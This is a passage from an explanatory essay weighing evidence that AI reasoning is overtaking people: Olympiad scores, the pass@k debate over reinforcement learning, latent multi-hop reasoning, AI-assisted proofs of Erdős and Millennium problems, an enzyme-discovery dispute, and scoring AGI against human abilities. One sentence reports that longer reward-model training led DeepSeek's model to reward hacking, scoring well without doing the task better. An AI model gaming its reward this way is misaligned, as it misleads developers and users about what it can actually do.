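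Some graders of the human contestants objected even to the word "official". In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of them calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few graders for their opinion isn't the same as going through the IMO's own channels. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and discuss scripts to keep the marks consistent. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Dolinar also told the press the IMO couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. His confirmation therefore covers the proofs Google handed in, but not how it got them. The methods matter because a company that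 generates a hundred proofs and submits the best one has an advantage over a student who has time to write only one.

At the time of the 2025 contest, no publicly available model was as good. The best models that *MathArena* tested scored a little under 40% on the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that none of these models solved the first problem, which was the easiest for people, and that even the experimental models couldn't find the answer to the sixth, which was the hardest.

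A year later in Shanghai, Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had solved all six problems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that it is the lightest of the three models in its family. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the company says that it received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and allowed no human intervention. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said all four scored 42. This was a private test, and his firm has invested in Anthropic. Still, he used models he could access himself, and those available to him a year earlier could not have done this.

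Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, and 29 points were enough for gold, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). If even one of the perfect AI scores is right, AI does better on these problems than about 99% of the best young mathematicians in the world. The contest can't show whether AI is better than the other seven, because the maximum score is 42. It also can't show how AI compares with professional mathematicians, whose problems may take years rather than hours.

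### New ability, or the same ability more often?

Prompting brought out abilities that models already had. Reinforcement learning might only do the same, more thoroughly. To find out, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model gets a problem right at least once in k tries. If its chance on each try is p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with only a 2% chance of solving a problem on a single try has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

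Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single try. After training, it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. Its average score on a single try has risen from 2% to 72%, but its score with 256 tries has fallen from 99% to 80%, because it no longer solves two problems that it used to solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, and ran similar comparisons in programming and in maths problems with pictures. The trained versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead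 by about 9 points at 128 tries. In their own training run, the single-try score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 tries kept falling. The trained model's solutions were also among those the base model was already likely to write, judging by the probabilities the base model gave them.

Rulin Shao and colleagues found further evidence of this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). When they trained a Qwen maths model with rewards handed out at random, its score on a standard set of maths problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach maths, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families, however, so the Qwen result is limited evidence about other models.

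Yue's result could partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers have only 1,000 possible values, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound chain for five out of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for four out of six. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small. The base models also caught up in programming, which is better evidence because a program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by luck.

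Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied to Yue in 2025 by having another model grade every chain of thought, and counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 tries on the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. So the base models probably caught up in maths partly by luck, unless the judging model was biased towards the tidier chains that training produces.

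Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied differently in *ProRL* (2025). They thought the earlier experiments had stopped too soon, so they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as maths and code. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed no matter how many tries it got. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some familiar maths tests, the trained model covered no more problems than the original, or even fewer, as Yue had found.

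Distillation trains a small model on the chains of thought of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained this way outperformed its base model, however many tries each was given. So the small model was capable of better reasoning than trial and error alone had produced.

These results fit together better than the papers' titles suggest, because greater reliability on short problems can become a new ability on long ones. For example, a base model that gets each step right 10% of the time would have a one in ten billion chance of solving a ten-step problem, so 256 tries would be no help. If practice on one-step problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would only have become more reliable on those problems. But its chance of solving the ten-step problem would rise to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and it would almost certainly succeed within 256 tries.

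Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested something like this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It got better at applying three or more, which it had never practised. Rewarding it for single operations did not bring this improvement. This is the kind of reasoning that matters for Hinton's argument, because the model combined steps it knew to reach a conclusion it hadn't stored.

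How much a model learns seems to depend a good deal on the choice of practice problems. If it gives a group of 16 answers to a problem, it learns nothing when all of them are right or all are wrong. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. In these tests, reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. A curriculum can keep problems at that level by starting with easy ones and moving to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, and its full title is a direct reply to Yue's.

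Whether an ability was "already there" before training also depends on how many tries the model gets. Yue and colleagues admit that, with an astronomical number of tries, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so every model would count as having every ability. They chose 128 to 1,024 tries because those numbers were practical to run. That is a sensible limit for an experiment, but an ability that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries is usable only if something else can pick out the right try, which a patient given 256 diagnoses couldn't do.

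If Yue's ceiling holds generally, the rapid gains since 2024 are a poor guide to the future, because they come from drawing out abilities the models already gained in pretraining. Models in Yue's tests were still far from the ceiling: with each of six training algorithms, the trained model's score on one try stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256 tries. Once models reached the ceiling, developers would need better base models. If *ProRL* and the later work are right, there is no fixed ceiling, and models can keep improving as long as developers can find enough checkable problems at the right level and pay for the training. The dispute matters a lot for Hinton's fourth premise, that improvement will continue for long enough, but much less for whether a model has already overtaken people at some task.

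The best evidence on this may be unavailable. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs. The leading American companies don't release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't check whether a base model would have produced the 2026 Olympiad proofs.

### Where no program can mark the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems that a program can mark. Most of the work people do for a living can't be marked that way, so how much this training helps with it depends largely on whether practice in maths and programming makes a model better at other things.

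This training clearly helps with neighbouring subjects. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. We would expect that order if o1 had become better at calculation and deduction but hadn't learned many more facts. The gains didn't extend to every kind of task at first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* shows that o1 scored only modestly on ARC-AGI, although its successor o3 did far better three months later.

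There is some evidence that reasoning also improved in subjects further from maths. Yang and colleagues compared models' quick answers with their answers after thinking, including those of the reasoning model QwQ and a Qwen model of the same size. Thinking lowered Qwen's score in law by 2.3 points but raised QwQ's by 10.5. In philosophy it raised Qwen's score by 3.8 points and QwQ's by 19.7, and in history it lowered Qwen's by 2 and raised QwQ's by 4. In political science QwQ did slightly worse after thinking. The two models differ in more than one way, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from drafting a contract. But the size of QwQ's gain in law suggests that it had learned more than how to do maths.

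DeepSeek's own results are more discouraging. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was unpleasant to read, so Guo and colleagues built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages and tested it after each one. In the table below, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval consist of open-ended requests, and another language model judges the replies.

| Test | Before the reasoning stage | After it | Finished model |
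|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| ArenaHard | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

The reasoning stage raised the maths score by 15 points but did little for open-ended requests. Similarly, when OpenAI asked people to compare o1-preview with GPT-4o, they much preferred o1-preview for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that were mainly about language.

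DeepSeek's big gains on open-ended requests came mostly in the last stage, when part of the reward came from a reward model, a network trained on 66,000 pairs of replies to predict which one is more helpful. DeepSeek could use it for only the last 400 training steps, because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task any better. A DeepSeek model judged the 66,000 pairs, and language models also marked the two tests, so part of the improvement may have been in writing replies that language models rate highly. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a reliable program can mark, and call the rest an open problem.

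Proofs are an intermediate case, because a program can't mark an ordinary written proof by looking at the last line. The Olympiad scores therefore suggest that developers have already got past the simplest kind of check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one way to do this. DeepSeek trained one model to mark proofs, using marks from human experts as examples, and then used that model's marks as the reward for another that wrote them. DeepSeek reports that the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO.

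This worked because mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, so the marking model had a clear standard to learn. Training a model to mark legal arguments would be harder. A program can check that a cited case exists, and perhaps that it says what the lawyer claims, but not whether the argument will persuade a judge. Experienced lawyers may disagree about that until the judgment comes out. If reasoning skills carry over between fields, practising on proofs and code will also make models better at legal argument, and Hinton can treat reasoning as one ability that is improving everywhere. If they don't, models could overtake the best lawyers at finding contradictions in a contract but remain mediocre at deciding which ones to raise in court.

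## Whether wide knowledge and better reasoning together produce discoveries

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why language models had memorised nearly everything people have written but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. His question bears on Hinton's sixth premise, that knowledge and reasoning together produce general ability.

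People have made discoveries in the way Patel described. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly read each other's work. Swanson suggested treating the disease with fish oil, and in 1989 a small trial found that it helped some patients. A model trained on both sets of papers would have the same information Swanson had.

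Amodei admitted that he didn't really have an answer. His best guess was that the models knew enough but weren't yet skilled enough to combine what they knew. He expected biology to benefit first, because discoveries there depend more on knowing many things than on thinking up a formula. He thought the models were "just on the cusp". If he was right, discoveries should have followed as the models' reasoning improved.

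The economist Tyler Cowen gave a different answer in 2023, joking that the models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), he was less sure, and repeated Patel's report that nobody had given him a good answer. The joke is partly right, because a chatbot computes nothing until someone sends it a prompt, whereas a biologist can think of a connection without being asked. Later in 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen proposed giving models something like daydreams, in which they would pair facts at random and keep any pair that looked interesting.

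The problem is that a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. At 100 tokens a pair, a model would have to write 50 trillion tokens to consider them all, over three times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. So a model that daydreams also needs to be good at judging which pairs are worth considering, which brings back Amodei's point about skill.

A third possible explanation is that facts a model learned separately don't meet inside the network. Researchers can test this one directly.

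### Joining two stored facts

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model needs to know that Stevie Wonder sang the song and who his mother was. Wonder connects the two facts, but the prompt doesn't name him. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) checked whether mentioning "Superstition" instead of another singer's song strengthened the network's internal signal for Wonder, and then whether strengthening that signal made the model use what it knew about his mother.

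For some types of question, the models took both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, there was strong evidence only that they took the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second, so making models bigger would not by itself have fixed their weakness at the second.

A right answer doesn't prove that a model combined the facts, because the model may have taken a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" just because the country often appears near her name. After the researchers removed such questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about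 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the Olympics question.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They taught models in one document that Russ's spouse is Hay, and in another that Hay was born in a place called Showing. The models did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They could answer when both facts had appeared in the same document, or when they were allowed to write out the steps. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining.

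In 2025, Anthropic's researchers observed a model successfully combining facts. They traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated an internal signal for Texas, which combined with the signal for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas signal with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was using the state as an intermediate step. But these facts are very common and often appear together in print, and a discovery can't rely on either condition.

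Joining rarer facts fails because a network processes its input in layers, and within one calculation information only moves forwards. Suppose a model works out in layer 20 that Russ's spouse is Hay, but looks up facts about Hay in layer 10. It then has the name too late to look up those facts. When Eden Biran and colleagues copied such late results back into an earlier layer, models correctly answered many of the questions they had previously got wrong.

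Balesni and colleagues also suspect that the network represents a name differently as an output than as an input. A model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns who Russ married, and to take "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born, so the result of the first lookup may not work as the start of the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, the lower layers identified the bridge correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to output it instead of reasoning from it.

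Writing out the steps solves both problems. Once the model has written "Hay", the name enters the network again at the first layer, in the same form as a name in a question. Changes to training can also help. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got small models to join facts by also training them to repeat each bridge name, so that the input "Hay" produced the output "Hay". *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that when new facts are written into a model in the form it uses for reading, the model combines them more often than facts it already knew.

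The reasoning models released since 2024 routinely write out their steps, so this failure explains much less about them than about GPT-4. But "Where was Russ's spouse born?" also identifies the two facts the model needs. Swanson had to recognize, without being asked, that it was worth finding out what makes blood less viscous, and the experiments on stored facts don't test that ability.

### Erdős problems

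Mathematicians have many unanswered questions. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

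So the mathematics was not new. The search was still useful, because an old paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms, and someone has to recognise the solution. The search succeeded through the wide knowledge in Hinton's first premise, but it didn't produce the kind of discovery Patel had asked about.

In 2026 an AI did solve an Erdős problem, with a proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had expected to be relevant. This is much closer to what Swanson did. The tools already existed, but nobody who knew them had thought of trying them on that problem.

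A single success is weak evidence of how often models can do this. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run is more informative because it includes the failures. With a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems, or about 3%. Some Erdős problems are open mainly because few people have worked on them, so these two solutions don't show that AI beat the best mathematicians. Still, a researcher who could solve 3% of the open problems on a list just by going through it would be in great demand.

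AI companies seldom publish their models' failure rates. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, complained that these companies rarely disclose the approaches their models tried without success. This makes the successes hard to judge and deprives other mathematicians of dead ends that often give them ideas.

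### The million-dollar problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. One of the others concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The problem is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't, so if the equations allow it, they sometimes stop describing real fluids.

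On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the answer is yes. In the proof, a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, acts on the fluid as it forms a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. About 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work by themselves and exchange messages, found the proof in 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million.

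The agents had some help from OpenAI's staff. About a hundred agents had first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, and the staff gave that solution to the groups working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also used software to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others.

People were also close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the seven problems solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working towards a solution for almost a year, using AI models from both companies. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about the two mathematicians.

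Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted, because they had kept their drafts in its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the drafts. It initially said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. If the drafts did influence the model, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can make discoveries on its own.

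Mathematicians believe the proof mainly because OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language for writing out proofs in full. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of this kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Lean's check involves no guessing, unlike a language model's, so mathematicians aren't relying on one chatbot to check another.

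But Lean checks only the code. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's code didn't match the argument in its 166-page paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

By late November, AI had contributed to claims about three of the seven problems. The table draws on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and, for Yang–Mills theory, on Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces.

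| Claim | Announced | Who had checked it | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed is possible with an outside force | 8 September, by OpenAI | Lean accepted the code, and mathematicians generally believe it | The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but was still reviewing it |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | 26 October, by OpenAI | Five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, and the other half of the problem was unsolved |
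| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November, by Alpöge, working with Claude | The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, using several independent checkers | No person had read the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes: infinite speed is possible without any outside force | 20 November, by Buckmaster and Alpöge | Nobody outside the team | The authors had not released the data needed to check a key step |

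None of these had won a prize. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

### What the proofs say about combining knowledge

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. A formula estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number, and if the hypothesis is true, the real count differs from the estimate as little as it can. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people best placed to judge the proof's code declared "full confidence" in it. They found that the statement it proves is the same as the one experts had already put in Lean's library.

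Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that, by his account, the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several existing methods, some of them from outside his field. He set the direction, but Claude supplied important ideas for the combination. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

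If that is right, it is the best answer yet to Patel's question, because the methods were known, hardly anyone was an expert in all of them, and a model that knew them all helped combine them. It would also fit Amodei's guess that the models of 2023 lacked skill more than knowledge. However, Lean can confirm only that the proof is right. The only evidence so far of who had which idea is the account of an employee of the company that makes Claude.

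The Yang–Mills proof suggests a more modest reading, in which AI is very good at completing a plan that people have already laid out. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, which had no obvious gap but was extremely complicated. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. On this view, AI succeeded partly because a company can run thousands of copies of it, while there was only one Balaban. Navier–Stokes also fits this view, since people were already close.

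Witten doesn't know of any such plan for the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a proof that the theory has no massless particles. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", but says he may end up looking foolish. The Riemann proof is some reason to doubt his guess, because few people thought that problem was nearly solved. The unsolved half of Yang–Mills would be a good test of whether models can do without a human plan.

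Mathematicians have learned little from these proofs so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very hard to get any human understanding out of the Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge's proof is much harder to learn from, with 17 million lines of code and over 250,000 pages of working that he hasn't released. He doesn't yet understand all of it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has begun writing an explanation for other mathematicians.

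Whether this matters depends on the work. AI, guided by people, has now proved a statement that somebody else wrote down and that the best specialists had failed to prove for 167 years. But mathematicians also choose which statements are worth proving, and they want proofs to give them ideas they can use elsewhere. Tao had hoped AI would be to mathematicians what a microscope is to biologists, but he fears it is instead producing answers without the insight that usually matters more.

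The volume of output makes the problem worse. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with proofs in Lean, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. Lean can check which proofs are correct, but it can't identify the few manuscripts that a specialist would want to read.

### The enzyme dispute

Amodei had expected wide knowledge to produce results in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the method. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most promising.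 One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. A similar pattern in bacteria had led scientists to CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes.

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* It claimed novelty for the pattern beside the enzyme. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published this, but Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

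In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replies that it knew of no published description of the system, that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. No established evidence contradicts these claims. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, and Anthropic didn't publish its exact prompts.

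If both sides are telling the truth, Claude independently found in a day something that a specialist group had already found, which would still be impressive. If Mestre's drafts reached the training data, Claude may only have recalled the answer, much as GPT-5 recalled old papers about Erdős problems. Testing an older version of Claude, trained before Mestre uploaded anything, could help settle this. If it found the same pattern in the same database, the drafts couldn't be the reason.

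Whether the system does anything useful is a larger question than credit, but nobody has established what it does. The work had not yet been peer reviewed in the autumn. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

The Lean community checked the Riemann proof in about a day. But a biologist who wants to know what an enzyme does has to make it, put it in cells and observe the effect, which may be ambiguous. Swanson's idea that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers cold, took three years to test in patients.

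A model would need to be right far more often in medicine than in mathematics to be equally helpful, because treatments take much longer to test than proofs take to check. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 proofs and 10 are right. A computer can throw out the other 990 overnight, so a 1% success rate is excellent. If the model proposes 1,000 treatments and 10 work, testing them all at 100 trials a year would take ten years and expose many patients to useless drugs.

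It also affects training, since Lean can check as many attempts as a developer likes, but a drug trial gives one result after years of work. Everything a proof needs can be derived from a few axioms, whereas a biologist may need a measurement that no one has made. Pinker's objection that a system can know only what someone has observed is much stronger here, because combining published papers will not reveal what an unstudied enzyme does.

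Wide knowledge could still be useful outside mathematics. A model that reads every paper could save biologists years by identifying which experiment to do first, as Swanson's comparison did. To find out whether models are good at this, researchers could have a model and specialists rank the same hundred untested ideas, and publish both lists before the experiments begin. The results would then show whose top-ranked ideas worked more often.

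## Human abilities the argument leaves out

Proving a theorem takes mainly knowledge and reasoning. Most jobs also take other abilities, such as remembering what a client said last month or seeing that a drawing is wrong. Hinton's fifth premise, that reasoning is the main thing models lack, is true only if models already have most of these other abilities.

### Ten abilities

Psychologists describe the other abilities with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's division between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Researchers gave many people many different tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so both tests probably measure the same ability. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this theory.

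Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Marcus is one of the 33 authors. They chose ten abilities, gave each 10 points, and scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on tasks adapted from tests for people:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
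|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from examples | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold a list, a tune or a picture in mind and change it | 2 | 4 |
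| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil, without making up facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, move a mouse quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

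GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 and lost only 3 points on reasoning, so perfect reasoning would have raised its total to just 60. Even GPT-4, which scored zero for reasoning, would have reached only 37 with full marks for it. Better reasoning also helps with other abilities, and probably accounts for much of the rise in mathematics scores. But GPT-4 would still have reached only 43 with full marks for mathematics too, so on this scoring the fifth premise was already false in 2023.

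Nobody seems to have scored the 2026 models. In August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the old scores. Early in 2026, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Newer models would surely gain some points. GPT-5 missed the reasoning points for working out hidden rules, which GPT-6 Astra has since done in unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. GPT-5 also got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which Gemini 4 Carbon produces much less often.

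Tests designed for people may not measure the same things in a model. Someone who can repeat a long list of words probably has a good memory in general, but a model can repeat the list perfectly and retain nothing the next day. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings on related practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks.

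The same paper reports that models' abilities have become less closely correlated. On four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Ranking models from less to more intelligent, as Alexander did in his reply to Pinker, is therefore harder now than it was in 2023.

### How to add up the scores

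A total of 57 sounds like a little more than halfway to a person, but it depends on letting strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean doesn't allow this to the same extent. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

Because GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, its geometric mean is 0 regardless of its other scores. If it had scored 1, the product would have been 7,257,600 and its tenth root about 4.9, or 49 on a scale of 100. The same extra point would have raised the ordinary total only from 57 to 58.

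Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the ordinary average flatters models because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 and gets 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

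He gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 rather than 0, but this number means very little. To avoid multiplying by zero, he replaced the storage score with one millionth of the human level. If he had chosen one billionth, the mean would have been 8. He also points out that his overall score of 24 is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. That match didn't last, because Gemini 3 Deep Think soon scored far higher on the same test, although nobody had solved the memory problem.

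Other critics accept the ordinary average but object to giving every ability the same weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a slow system can still learn over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He also wants researchers to repeat tests after a delay, because a model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow. His illustrative weights, based partly on studies of people, include 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. With the full set, GPT-5 would score about 64, more than with equal weights.

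This is an odd result for someone who thinks equal weights hide the lack of memory. It comes from using data on how abilities vary among people. Nearly everyone can form new memories, so we can't learn much about who is more intelligent from differences in this ability. Memory could still be essential to intelligence, just as a heart is essential to thinking even though everyone has one.

Henry Molaison's case shows what is wrong with both kinds of average. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and he lost the ability to form new long-term memories of facts and events. He later scored 112 on an IQ test but needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. If we give him 0 for storage and 10 for everything else, his ordinary average is 90, which hides how badly the loss affected him. His geometric mean is 0, which is absurd for a man who could hold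 a conversation and do crosswords. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### Learning on the job

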